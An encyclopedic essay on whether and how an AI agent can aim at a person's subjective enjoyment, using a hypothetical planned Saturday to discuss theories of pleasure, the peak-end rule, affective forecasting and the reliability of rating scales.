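# Subjective enjoyment as a goal for AI systems

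## What it means to give a machine enjoyment as its goal

Subjective enjoyment is a person's positive experience of what she is doing or undergoing, as she herself assesses it. People have always asked others to arrange it for them, and they can now ask an AI agent, a program that can search the web, make bookings and send messages on someone's behalf. This request fits poorly with a common way of building such systems, which is to pick a goal whose success a computer can check and then have the system get better at reaching it. Philosophers and economists argued about whether anyone could measure pleasure long before computers existed, and much of that argument also applies to AI systems.

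Suppose Mara asks an agent to arrange a Saturday she will enjoy. A stranger could not confirm that the agent had succeeded just by checking that the boat left on time, the sun shone and the restaurant had excellent reviews, because Mara might still have spent the whole day wishing she were at home. If she had asked for the cheapest train to the coast instead, anyone with the price list could have checked the agent's choice without asking Mara.

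Either request involves three jobs: specifying the goal (deciding what counts as success), supplying it (acting to bring it about), and evaluating the outcome (checking whether it happened). Mara's train request specifies the goal almost completely, and evaluating the outcome only takes a look at the fares. For the Saturday, all three jobs are hard, and each can fail separately. The agent might correctly work out that Mara loves swimming in cold water, then book a pool that turns out to be heated. Or it might give her a wonderful day and conclude from her silence that she hated it. A worse failure occurs when the same mistake affects two jobs. If the agent assumes that an enjoyable Saturday is a full one, and then evaluates the day by counting the activities Mara completed, it will give an exhausting day a top rating.

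Mara's self-assessment is her own judgement of her experience, which she can give before, during or after the event. Optimisation is a search through possible actions, or possible versions of a system, for whatever scores highest on some measure. A computer has to be able to calculate that measure, and it cannot calculate Mara's enjoyment. Developers therefore choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that the system optimises in place of what people want from it. In training, the proxy is often a reward, a number that the training procedure assigns to each of the system's attempts before altering the system to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The term "reward" does not imply that the system enjoys anything, and the only enjoyment at issue here is Mara's. If the reward is the number of stars she gives on Saturday night, the stars are also a proxy, even though they come straight from her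 self-assessment, because she may have given five out of politeness.

### Enjoyment, happiness and well-being

Well-being is the broadest of the related ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses the word for whatever is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to merely useful to her. Hedonists hold that this is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists think it is getting what she wants, and objective list theorists name goods such as knowledge or friendship that may benefit her even if she does not enjoy them. Mara does not need to settle this dispute, because she asked for a day she would enjoy. An agent that replaced the beach with a seminar on pensions because the seminar would do her more good would not have done what she asked. Her well-being is a separate goal, though it still limits what the agent should do to please her.

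Happiness is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) distinguishes between writers who use the word for a life that goes well for the person leading it and those who use it for a state of mind. The second group disagree about which state. Some identify happiness with the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience, others with a person's emotional condition as a whole. Someone in deep distress might keep busy enough that most of her experience is pleasant, breaking down only in occasional quiet moments. She would count as happy on the first view but not on the second. If Mara is that person, a Saturday of pleasant distractions would meet her request but leave her, on the second view, as unhappy as before.

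Life satisfaction is even further from enjoyment. It is a favourable attitude to one's life as a whole, and a suffering artist who cares more about her work than her moods might have it while feeling dreadful. Some research suggests that people make up their ratings of life satisfaction on the spot, influenced by the weather or a coin they have just found, though whether this undermines the ratings is disputed. Even someone who judges carefully has to decide how good her life must be to satisfy her, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, her values may not settle this. She might reasonably be satisfied with two out of ten or hold out for nine. A cancer patient may be more satisfied with his life than before the diagnosis, because he now puts more weight on gratitude and fortitude, and yet not think himself any better off. An agent scored on Mara's life satisfaction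 could therefore raise its score by coaxing her to be grateful for what she has, without improving any hour of her week.

Her enjoyment of one Saturday covers a shorter time and is about something more specific, so this kind of slippage is less likely. But how she feels during the day can still conflict with how she rates it on Sunday.

### Two accounts of pleasure

Enjoyment is a kind of pleasure, a word philosophers use broadly for all good feeling. They disagree about what makes an experience pleasant, and the answer affects what a questionnaire or sensor should measure.

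On the felt-quality account, Mara's swim is pleasant because of how it feels. *An Honest Look at Hybrid Theories of Pleasure*, a paper in the journal *Philosophical Studies*, states the claim in a minimal form: there is some set of felt qualities such that, necessarily, an experience is a pleasure if and only if it has one of them. The obvious objection is that pleasures seem to have very little in common, since eating a hamburger feels nothing like reading Shakespeare. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick searched his own experience for a shared quality and found only that all his pleasures seemed desirable. Defenders reply that pleasantness could be a higher-order quality, like the vividness shared by an experience of vivid red and an experience of vivid green.

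On the attitudinal account, an experience is a pleasure for Mara if and only if she has a certain favourable attitude, a "pro-attitude", towards it. In Chris Heathwood's version, which the same paper sets out, that attitude is a desire. A sensation is a pleasure at a given time if the person wants, at that time and for its own sake, this very sensation to be occurring. A swim that Mara wanted yesterday and now regrets therefore does not count, and neither does the cold she puts up with for the sake of her health. The account can cover very different pleasures, since people can want all sorts of things. But it has to say that a sensation is pleasant because Mara wants it, when it sounds more natural to say that she wants it because it is pleasant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) also gives a counterexample adapted from Plato, in which a person intensely wants to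 go on scratching an itch, and does so, with no pleasure at all.

Aydede (2014), in *How to Unify Theories of Sensory Pleasure*, criticises both accounts. The hybrid theory in *An Honest Look at Hybrid Theories of Pleasure* combines elements of each, holding that pleasant experiences are the ones that dispose us to desire them because of how they feel.

If pleasure is a felt quality, it is natural to suppose that Mara's Saturday contains a quantity of it that rises and falls, and that the task is to measure it. The eighteenth-century philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought that the value of a pleasure depended chiefly on its intensity and duration. In *Mathematical psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined an instrument for measuring pleasure, a "psychophysical machine" that would register its height in a person from moment to moment. According to *Edgeworth's Hedonimeter and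 the Quest to Measure Utility* (Colander, 2007), Edgeworth argued that utility was directly measurable and put his hopes in new developments in "physio-psychology".

Without the machine, the closest we can get is to ask Mara every so often how good she feels, but asking may distort her answer. Tasks that demand attention reduce some of the brain's resting activity, and that activity may include whatever keeps track of how good one feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises the possibility that trying to inspect a pleasure has the same effect. This conjecture would help explain why early laboratory psychologists, who used introspection as a method, could not agree on whether pleasure had one distinctive feel, several or none.

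If pleasure is an attitude, it is better to ask Mara whether she wants the experience to continue. Whether she stays in the water or gets out is also evidence. Pleasure and pain are inside people's heads and hard to measure, so economists also turned to behaviour, treating well-being as the satisfaction of preferences, which people reveal when they choose. But people often choose things they want without enjoying them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being recounts Derek Parfit's case of a drug, free and always available, that gives its user no pleasure but leaves her with a very strong desire for it every morning and quite severe suffering if she goes without. Someone who saw only her choices would think she loved the drug, when in fact she gets no enjoyment from it.

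A further problem for this account is explaining what makes one pleasure more intense than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* points out that anyone who denies that pleasure has to feel like anything can't appeal to felt intensity. The obvious candidate is strength of desire, but Sidgwick also objected to this, on the grounds that excitement often adds motivation out of proportion to the pleasure.

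Suppose Mara spends an hour feeding coins into an arcade machine, feeling flat but not wanting to stop. She then spends an hour half asleep on the beach, feeling good and not conscious of wanting anything in particular. An agent that samples her feelings will plan another hour on the beach, while an agent that records how long she stays and how reluctantly she leaves will plan another hour in the arcade. A defender of Heathwood's definition could reply that Mara wants to win, not to have the sensation of playing for its own sake, so the arcade hour contains no pleasure on his view either. That seems right, but an agent that sees only the coins she spends cannot tell which of these she wants.

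It can also be hard to tell which part of the day caused the enjoyment. In experiments, people liked a drink better after being shown a smiling face they were unaware of seeing, presumably because the good feeling attached itself to the next thing they noticed. Mara may similarly credit the restaurant for a mood that came from her swim. The wording of the question matters too. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe noticed that enjoying riding with someone is different from enjoying the thought that one is riding with them, and a person can have either without the other. Mara might be delighted to be out on a boat but find the boat itself rather dull, and an agent that asks only whether she was glad to have gone won't learn that she found it dull.

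Defining enjoyment by Mara's own assessment, as here, means that the agent is trying to satisfy her judgement. It does not require a choice between the two accounts.

### Three difficulties

Only Mara can report her enjoyment firsthand. Edgeworth imagined a machine that would register pleasure "exactly according to the verdict of consciousness", apart from some random error, but even then the person wearing it would be the standard for its accuracy. Yet Mara's report can be wrong. If the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry is right that people can have a pleasure without noticing it, she may have enjoyed the walk back to the station more than she could tell anyone. Evidence from psychology or from her physiology can also give the agent reasons to doubt what she reports.

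Unlike a booking program, which cannot change train fares to make its task easier, an agent that plans Mara's Saturdays week after week can change Mara herself. Her tastes might drift towards whatever is easy for the agent to arrange. On the attitudinal account, a change in what she wants from an experience is a change in what is pleasant for her, so her glowing reports would be true. Philosophers of well-being discuss a similar case. A young man who has lived in a monastery since early childhood is free to leave and become a cook or a gardener, but he has no conception of either life and chooses to stay. He gets what he wants, but it remains an open question whether his life would have gone better outside.

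Finally, some of Mara's enjoyment comes from doing things herself. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give a person any experiences she liked for the rest of her life, such as writing a great novel, without her knowing that she was on it. He thought it would be a big mistake to plug in, partly because "we want to do certain things" and not only to have the experience of doing them. Hedonists have replies, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns against dismissing their view because of this one example. But Mara's case does not depend on settling that argument. Hedonists also point out that people get more pleasure from reading or playing a game when they are immersed in it than when they are trying to maximise their pleasure, and immersion requires having something to do. Perhaps Mara would have liked to spend an evening with the map and the tide tables, working out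 whether she could reach the island and get back before the water rose, but the agent has sent her a finished itinerary with the crossing times filled in.

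## Enjoyment during, after and before an experience

Mara might ignore the itinerary and spend Friday evening using the tide tables to plan her own crossing to the island on Saturday. To learn whether she enjoyed the trip, an agent could message her every hour while she was there, ask her on Sunday how the day had been, or ask her on Friday night how much she expected to like it. Her answers can differ so much that an agent trying to raise one of them would plan a different Saturday from an agent trying to raise another.

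Experienced enjoyment is the enjoyment Mara feels moment by moment, added up over the episode. Remembered enjoyment is the overall rating she gives the episode afterwards. Predicted enjoyment is how much she expects to enjoy it before it happens. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, draw the same distinctions using the economists' word "utility". They call the pleasure or distress of a single moment "instant utility" and add "decision utility", the weight an outcome has in someone's choices. Economists who relied on decision utility alone assumed that a rational person's choices show what she enjoys.

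The paper challenges this assumption with the example of a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. One gives him an electric shock whenever he takes out the toast. He gasps and pulls his hand away, but by the next morning he has forgotten, so he is as willing to use that toaster as the other. A system that learned his tastes from his choices would conclude that he had no preference between the toasters.

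### Adding up the moments

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) illustrate the idea of a total with a course of painful daily injections. Someone who has nine injections instead of seven suffers the pain of two more. Adding up pain this way depends on assumptions about pain and pleasure that *Back to Bentham?* sets out as axioms.

The axioms apply to a profile, which is a record of how good or bad each moment of an episode felt. Joining a neutral stretch to a profile, one that feels neither good nor bad, leaves its total unchanged. Improving any moment never lowers the total. And if one stretch has a higher total than another, putting it in the other's place improves the whole episode, whatever comes before or after. Given a technical condition about continuity, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin prove that anyone who accepts these axioms must rank episodes by

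total enjoyment = ∫ v(enjoyment at time t) dt

where v is a function that gives a neutral moment the value zero and never falls as enjoyment rises. It may still count a very good moment for much more than its rating suggests. To add up the ratings as they stand, one needs another axiom: raising two profiles by the same amount for the same length of time never changes which of them is better.

Mara's ratings would have to meet demanding conditions. She must be able to recognise a neutral point, which the paper defends by comparing pleasure with temperature. People who put each hand in a separate pail of warm water, one warmer than the other, eventually report that both hands feel neither hot nor cold. Her scale must also keep the same meaning throughout. This is plausible for one Saturday, but the paper accepts that it would probably fail in a comparison of her experiences as a baby and as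 an adult.

In the paper's account, the axiom about replacing one stretch with another concerns feelings, not activities. The axiom seems to fail because Mara's preference between a strenuous afternoon walk and a book depends on whether she played tennis all morning. The paper's reply is that her tired legs will already have lowered the walk's ratings. It follows that the total depends only on how long she spends at each level of enjoyment, not on the order of the moments.

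People do seem to care about order, though. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) collects evidence that they prefer sequences that improve, including rising payments that bring in less money overall. Adding up Mara's hourly ratings could still capture this preference if an improving day feels better while it is happening. But the ratings will leave it out if she simply thinks that a day that gets better is a better day.

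### The peak and the end

When people look back on an episode, they often rate it as if they had sampled only two moments of it. The peak-end rule is

remembered enjoyment ≈ (peak + end) / 2

where the peak is the rating at the most intense moment (the best one in a pleasant episode and the worst in a painful one) and the end is the rating near the finish. The length of the episode does not appear in the formula, and psychologists call people's failure to take it into account duration neglect.

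Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested the rule on 32 male students at the University of California. In the short trial, each student held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with his other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the experimenters warmed the water to about 15°C, which was still painful but less so for most of them. Half the students did the short trial first. Each then had to choose which trial to repeat, and 22 chose the long one, although it added 30 seconds of pain to the short one.

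The students had turned a dial to show their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. In both trials, discomfort had reached a little over 8 after 60 seconds. For 21 students it then fell by at least two points as the water warmed, and 17 of them chose the long trial. The other 11 felt little or no improvement, and six of them chose the short trial while five chose the long one. This fits the rule, because the long trial did not end any better for them. In a replication without the dial, 24 of 37 students also chose the long trial, so the dial did not cause the effect by drawing attention to particular moments.

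Most of the students knew which trial had lasted longer but did not use the information. After comparing the durations, one muttered that his choice "doesn't seem to make much sense". The researchers doubted that anyone who chose the long trial would have kept his hand in the slowly warming water if offered a towel after 60 seconds.

The same pattern appears with pleasant experiences. Fredrickson and Kahneman showed people short plotless films, some pleasant, such as views of a coral reef, and some unpleasant. Each film had a version of about 45 seconds and one of about two minutes. For the pleasant films, the peak-end average correlated at 0.77 with people's later ratings. The length of the film correlated at only 0.06 with those ratings after controlling for the peak-end average.

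The broadest evidence comes from *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022), which pooled 174 effect sizes. Peak-end scores had a correlation of 0.581 with overall ratings (95% confidence interval 0.487 to 0.661), accounting for about a third of the variation in ratings. Duration had essentially no effect. The plain average of all the moments predicted the ratings about as well, so the peak-end rule is a good predictor, but its success is weak evidence that people consult only the peak and the end.

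The two formulas will often rank experiences similarly anyway. In *Peak-End rule versus average utility*, Cojuharenco and Ryvkin show that this happens when people differ in how they perceive the same thing, and when impressions persist, so that one good moment tends to lead into another.

Mara's Saturday differs from the experiments reviewed by Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, who note that these used short episodes in which people were passive, and that none mixed pleasant and unpleasant moments. Miron-Shatz (2009), in *Evaluating multiepisode events*, looked for the limits of the rule in experiences with many parts, using samples of 810 people in the United States, 820 in France and 805 in Denmark. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* summarises similar research on how people rated a whole day. The best predictor of their rating was the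 average of their feelings, weighted by how long each episode lasted, and they largely ignored how the day ended. The same paper cites evidence that peak and end lose their influence when more time passes before the rating, with the change coming somewhere between three and seven weeks.

The form of the question also affects ratings. Back (2025) found that peak and end effects on well-being ratings depended on whether the question was global or more specific. In an early experiment by Varey and Kahneman, people read discomfort ratings that someone had supposedly given every five minutes, and they judged the series 2-5-8-4 much less unpleasant than 2-5-8. They had no experience of their own to remember. Liersch and McKenzie (2008), in *Duration neglect by numbers*, argue that the numerical format causes duration neglect, which they eliminated by using graphs.

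### Two Saturdays

Suppose the agent can forecast exactly how Mara would rate each hour of two possible Saturdays on a scale from 0 to 10. On Saturday A, she would spend four hours on a beach and rate each hour 6. On Saturday B, she would spend an hour each on a cold wait for the ferry, a swim, a slow bus ride and dinner, and rate them 3, 9, 3 and 7.

| What the agent tries to raise | Saturday A | Saturday B | What it books |
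|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the hourly ratings | 24 | 22 | A |
| Peak-end average | 6 | 8 | B |
| Average of the hourly ratings | 6 | 5.5 | A |

An agent aiming for a high peak-end average has no reason to do anything about the ferry queue or the bus. Without them, Mara would have a two-hour Saturday rated 9 and 7, which would still score 8. The agent also has a reason to end an experience early. If Mara could stay on the beach for a fifth hour, which she would rate 5, the peak-end average of Saturday A would drop from 6 to 5.5, so the agent would send her home.

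The agent that adds up ratings would keep her there, because the extra hour brings the total to 29. It would also keep her there for a miserable hour rated 2, since on a scale from 0 to 10 every rating above 0 adds to the total. The axiom about neutral stretches prevents this, but the agent needs Mara's neutral point to apply it. If that point is 5, the hours of Saturday A are worth 1 each, for a total of 4, and those of Saturday B are worth −2, 4, −2 and 2, for a total of 2. The extra hour rated 5 then adds nothing, and an hour rated 2 subtracts 3.

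Saturday A still wins on this count, but only if a point of enjoyment is worth the same everywhere on the scale. Mara might think one hour at 9 is worth far more than four at 6. If each hour counts for the square of its distance from neutral, with bad hours still negative, Saturday A scores 4 and Saturday B scores −4 + 16 − 4 + 4 = 12. That scoring satisfies the first three axioms. An agent told to maximise experienced enjoyment therefore can't determine which Saturday to book until someone has found out how much each rating is worth to Mara.

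An agent with the clear goal of raising the rating Mara gives on Sunday can also go wrong, because the peak-end average is only a proxy for that rating. If she judges days as the research on whole days suggests, she will rate Saturday A higher, and an agent built to follow the peak-end rule will have booked the wrong day. It would do better to learn from her ratings of earlier Saturdays.

### Forecasting enjoyment

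People make systematic mistakes when they predict how future events will make them feel, so Mara's answer on Friday could be wrong, even if asking her then seems simpler. Psychologists call this kind of prediction affective forecasting, and Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert did much of the best-known work on it. Wilson, Meyers and Gilbert (2003) studied supporters of George W. Bush and Al Gore around the 2000 US presidential election. Both groups greatly overestimated how much the result would affect their general happiness.

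Kahneman and Sugden (2005) attribute such errors to people underestimating how far they will adapt to new circumstances and exaggerating the importance of whatever they are attending to (the focusing illusion). *Back to Bentham?* adds that people often judge a long-lasting state by the moment of entering it. Someone who tries to imagine life as a paraplegic, for example, may imagine the accident instead. In two experiments, people also could not predict how their liking for ice cream, low-fat yogurt or music would change over a week of eating or listening to it repeatedly.

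On Friday, when Mara thinks about Saturday B, she will probably think about the swim and not the bus. If the agent only had to raise her predicted enjoyment, it could show her some good photographs of the bay that evening without booking anything.

Mara may not learn much from being wrong, either. Schwarz and Xu (2011) argue in *Why don't we learn from poor choices?* that people's expectations, choices and memories agree with one another, which hides what they could learn from how they actually felt. The Bush and Gore supporters, for example, later remembered their feelings after the election as matching their extreme predictions. An agent that compared Mara's forecast on Friday with her memory on Sunday might find that they matched exactly and take this as proof that the day had gone as planned.

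Mara's forecasts are still useful. According to Levine, people predict the intensity of an emotion more accurately than their overall emotional response, so her answer to "How thrilling will the swim be?" may be more reliable than her answer to "How happy will this weekend make you?"

Expectations may also change the experience itself. Rutledge and colleagues (2014) studied this with a smartphone game that 18,420 people played. In each of 30 rounds, players chose between a certain reward and a gamble, and every two or three rounds they reported how happy they felt. According to Gershman, their answers were strongly predicted by recent prediction errors, the differences between the rewards they received and the rewards they expected.

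Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, turn this idea into a formula. Reinforcement learning is the method of training by reward, and the formula applies to anything that learns in this way:

happiness now = reward received + γ × (new estimate of future rewards) − (old estimate)

The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. In their example, an airline passenger gets a free drink and then hears that the engines have failed. The drink is a small reward, but her estimate of future rewards falls sharply, so she is unhappy. A nervous passenger who had expected the plane to crash lowers her estimate much less, so she can be happy about the drink.

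This would mean that the agent could improve Mara's day on the island by telling her to expect rain. The trick would eventually stop working. Daswani and Leike prove that an agent with perfect knowledge of its world has an expected happiness of zero, because pleasant surprises and disappointments cancel out. Once Mara knew that her Saturdays were always good, a good Saturday would add nothing to her happiness on this measure.

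The data do not show that her enjoyment works like this. When Daswani and Leike fitted their model to the players' reports, the mean correlation was 0.56. Rutledge and colleagues' model reached 0.60, and a model that equated happiness with the reward accumulated so far reached 0.59. Daswani and Leike call their comparison inconclusive. Expected rewards in the game were close to zero, so a reward was nearly the same as a better-than-expected reward.

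### Liking, wanting and reward

In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that he had made himself use TikTok to learn about it while his company was building a video app. The Next Web's *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (2026) reports that he started with ten minutes before bed and worked up to a three-hour session one Saturday. He said he was "really enjoying it in the moment like a drug", and afterwards he deleted the app.

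Hourly ratings of that afternoon would presumably have been high, and an agent that counted minutes would have scored it highly too. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but they can diverge, as they do in Parfit's case of the drug that gives its user no pleasure, and as they did in a trial of relationship-seeking AI in which liking fell while attachment grew. Altman, by his own account, liked what he was watching, so his remark shows a different conflict, between what someone enjoys and what he thinks of it once he has stopped. If he had kept scrolling for an hour after the videos began to bore him, that hour would have been wanting without liking, but it would have looked the same as the others in a record of time spent.

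Butlin's *AI Alignment and Human Reward* considers whether a system should focus on what makes people come to value things in the first place, rather than on liking or wanting. Butlin defines a person's reward function as her innate disposition to treat certain stimuli as good or bad for the purpose of learning what to value. Food and some kinds of social contact count as good from the start, and injury counts as bad, but Mara had to learn to value ice cream, books and her friends.

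Butlin tests a target by asking whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it. Human reward does fairly well on this test. A high-reward life would contain plenty of food and little physical suffering, and it would contain good relationships if social rewards require real ones. It might also contain knowledge and skill, since some researchers think progress in learning is itself rewarding.

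His first objection concerns where the learner ends and its environment begins. In standard reinforcement learning, reward reaches the learner from outside. But Mara's brain must generate its own reward signals from what she perceives, so on this model the learner is a part of her mind, and someone could give it a high-reward life by stimulating her brain directly. It is also unclear how pleasure relates to reward. If they are the same, a life on Nozick's experience machine would score very well. People also seem to learn what to value through several systems, which may use different reward functions. Finally, reinforcement learning may be a poor model of how people choose, in which case they have no reward function.

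The last of these doubts seems the most serious for a designer who wants to use the reward function to plan Mara's weekend. The brain-stimulation and experience-machine cases show the danger of maximizing reward too aggressively, and the designer could try to rule such outcomes out. But if her brain contains several reward functions that assign different values to Saturday B, the designer has to decide which one to use, and the theory of reward gives no way to choose.

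### Whose judgement should count

The case for letting the experiencing person decide is that Mara has to live through every hour of the day, including the ones she will forget. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, asks whether a doctor should prolong a painful procedure if a milder ending would lead the patient to judge it less bad. *Back to Bentham?* describes a trial in which doctors did this with 682 patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. For half of them, chosen at random, the doctors left the tube in place for about a minute longer than necessary. These patients rated the procedure as less unpleasant overall, but the extra minute was mildly uncomfortable, so the doctors made the procedure worse if only the moments count.

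But they wanted to find out whether a better memory would make patients more willing to return for examinations they needed, and skipping those examinations may lead to far more suffering than a minute's discomfort. Moment-by-moment enjoyment can also leave out things that Mara cares about. She might hate most of a hard climb and still be right to prefer it to an afternoon on the sofa. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin allow for this by applying their theory only where "a separate value judgment" has already made experienced utility a relevant criterion.

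The case for counting remembered enjoyment is that Mara's Saturday lasts a few hours, but she may keep the memory for decades, and it will affect what she does next. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin write that remembered utility is the only kind people can learn to maximise from their own experience. But *Forgetting to remember our experiences* (2017) reports that people systematically overestimate how much they will look back on their experiences. They still want to, but the experiences come to mind less and less, so they forget to do it. Memories can also be wrong. On average, the students in the cold-water experiment reported that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, which Kahneman and colleagues call "simply wrong".

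Mara could instead reflect on the day with both her hourly ratings and her overall impression in front of her, which would avoid some of the mistakes. *Back to Bentham?* mentions unpublished experiments in which people who compared a long painful profile directly with a short one almost always chose the short one, even though most people who judged profiles one at a time followed the peak-end rule. Reflection also lets Altman count his afternoon against TikTok without denying that he enjoyed it.

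Reflection has its own faults, however. The reflecting person is still judging from one moment, in one mood, and attending to only some parts of the day. She may also be judging something other than enjoyment. If Mara was brought up to think idleness is shameful, she might condemn a lazy afternoon she enjoyed throughout, and an agent that followed her verdict would stop booking the afternoons she most enjoys. An agent that prepares the summary she reflects on could also influence her verdict by what it puts at the top.

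None of this entitles the agent to overrule Mara. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin think that the evidence weakens one argument against paternalism, the claim that people generally know what is good for them. They add that the better arguments, the value of freedom and the danger of abused power, still stand. An agent that has forecast Saturday B correctly can show Mara its forecast for all four hours and ask whether the swim is worth the queue and the bus.

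## Asking people what they enjoy

Before an agent can show Mara a forecast of Saturday B, it has to learn what she likes, and the obvious way is to ask her. Elicitation is any procedure for getting people to reveal what they enjoy or value. Procedures range from a two-second question that Mara answers with a single digit to much longer ones that produce pages of conversation.

Asking for a single rating takes the least effort. On Saturday night the agent asks Mara how much she enjoyed the day from 0 to 10, and she types 7. Some researchers defend single questions, including Helliwell and colleagues (2026) in *Why single-item measures of wellbeing are best*. But if the day consisted of a boat trip, a lunch and a museum, the agent can't tell from one number which of them to book again. It would have to try many combinations of activities first.

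Experience sampling measures enjoyment at separate moments of the day. Mara's phone buzzes at random times, and each time she records what she is doing, who she is with and how much she is enjoying it. This gives the agent ratings for particular activities, such as a 3 for the bus. Answering on the spot leaves little time for her memory to distort the ratings. But the prompts interrupt the experiences they are meant to measure, and she can't answer them during some activities, such as swimming. If she ignores the prompts when she is absorbed in something and answers them when she is standing in a queue, her record will make the day look duller than it was.

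With the Day Reconstruction Method, which Daniel Kahneman and colleagues introduced in 2004, people answer questions about their day on the following day. Mara divides her Saturday into episodes, notes when each one began and ended, what she was doing and who was there, and then rates how she felt during each. Going through the day in order is meant to bring back the details, so that she doesn't simply give every episode her overall impression of the day. She rates the swim too, and the agent knows how long it lasted. But the ratings still come from memory, and each episode gets only one set of them. If a boat trip was dull except for one wonderful minute when some seals appeared, she may just rate it as dull. The method also takes a lot of work.

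### Why one 7 need not equal another

All three methods produce numbers, and averaging or adding them relies on assumptions that Fabian and colleagues (2024) set out. The steps on the scale must be equally large, so that going from 3 to 4 is as big an improvement as going from 5 to 6. Different people must use the scale in the same way, and each person must use it consistently over time.

Suppose Mara has rated four beach days 5, 5, 6 and 6, and four boat days 3, 4, 8 and 9. The boat days have the higher average, 6 against 5.5. But perhaps she feels little difference between the days she rates above 6. If her 8 would be 6.5 on an evenly spaced scale and her 9 would be 7, the boat average falls to about 5.1, below the beach average, even though the order of her ratings hasn't changed. The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued in 2019 that some respacing of this kind could reverse virtually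 any finding based on such scales.

Respacing the scale can't always reverse the ranking. If the boat days had scored 5, 6, 8 and 9, at least as many boat days as beach days would score above any point on the scale, so no respacing would put the beach ahead. Even where a reversal is possible, it may require a very strange scale. *A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that researchers should ask how close people's scales come to having equal steps, because small departures may make no practical difference.

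Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tried to find out. People in the United States and the United Kingdom rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then arranged the numbers along a line so that the distances between them matched how they had understood the scale. The researchers gave each person a score:

non-linearity = (standard deviation of the gaps) / (largest standard deviation possible)

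Someone with equal steps scores 0, and someone with one step that covers the entire scale scores 1. Among the 883 people who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average was 0.174 (95% confidence interval 0.161 to 0.187) after adjustments, including one for people who did not bother to move the sliders far enough. A single uneven step would have to be about three times as large as each of the others to produce a score of 0.174. About 36% of people said they had wanted equal steps. The researchers also compared people's ratings of their own height with their actual height, which gave an average of about 0.14.

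Kaiser and Lepinteur then reproduced 73 papers on well-being, with 28,522 estimates, and looked for the mildest respacing that would change the sign of each estimate. They could reverse about 60% of the estimates if they allowed any respacing, but only about 25% if they allowed no more unevenness than their participants had shown on average. Under that limit, the share was close to zero among the main results that were statistically significant at the 5% level. The relative sizes of effects were much more sensitive to respacing. For example, plausible respacings could substantially change estimates of how much income would make up for being unemployed.

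So Mara's ratings are probably a better guide to whether she prefers boats or beaches than to how many hours on a bus a swim is worth. The agent should be somewhat cautious even about the first conclusion, because it has only eight answers, while the published estimates typically draw on thousands.

*The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) defends these measures by showing that they predict what people do. Kaiser and Oswald used surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia to check whether satisfaction with a home, partner, job or health in one year predicted moving, separating, changing jobs or going to hospital in the next. In 9 of 12 comparisons, the satisfaction rating alone predicted better than a set of variables such as income, education and marital status. The margins were often tiny.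 For moving house in the United Kingdom, the model with the satisfaction rating explained 17.7% of the variation and the other model explained 17.3%.

Each point of lost satisfaction also added a similar amount to the chance of leaving. We would expect this if the steps on the scale were equal, but it doesn't prove that they are, because an uneven scale and an uneven reaction to dissatisfaction could cancel out.

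Differences between people matter once Mara's sister comes along and the agent tries to raise the sum of their ratings. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, measured how people use scales by asking calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everyone, such as how dark a circle is. Their 3,358 online participants answered on the same slider from 0 to 100 that they used to rate their lives. People who gave higher numbers on the calibration questions also tended to give higher numbers for their own well-being. Two quantities were enough to describe each person's habits fairly well:

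person's answer ≈ shifter + stretcher × average person's answer

If Mara has a shifter of 20 and a stretcher of 0.6, she will answer 50 when the average person answers 50, but only 74 when the average person answers 90. If her sister uses the whole scale, the sister's ratings will change more than Mara's for the same change in enjoyment. An agent that plans their Saturdays by adding up the two ratings will therefore favour the sister's preferences.

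Benjamin and colleagues found that the variation in well-being between people shrank by more than half once they accounted for scale use and random error in the answers. But they designed their correction for averages and other group statistics. With only a few calibration questions, the corrected score for any one person is biased and noisy, so the agent could not just show the sisters some grey circles and trust their adjusted scores. Some people also use only a few focal values on the scale (Barrington-Leigh, 2024). If the sister says 5 for every day she didn't love, the agent will learn very little about how those days differed.

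Mara may also use the scale differently a month later. When Benjamin and colleagues repeated their questions after a median of seven weeks, nearly 90% of the variation between people in the stretcher persisted, but only about half of the variation in the shifter did. Kaiser (2026) points out in *Some comments on Benjamin et al* that changes in the shifter over time are a problem even for studies that compare each person only with herself.

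Suppose Mara rates a swim 9 in May and, after a summer of good Saturdays, rates the same swim 7 in September. She may enjoy swimming less, which psychologists would attribute to adaptation. Or she may enjoy it as much as ever but rate it more strictly. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, call the second possibility rescaling and note that nobody has definitively separated the two. If Mara enjoys swimming less, the agent should probably find her something new to do, but if she has only become stricter in her ratings, it should leave the swim alone.

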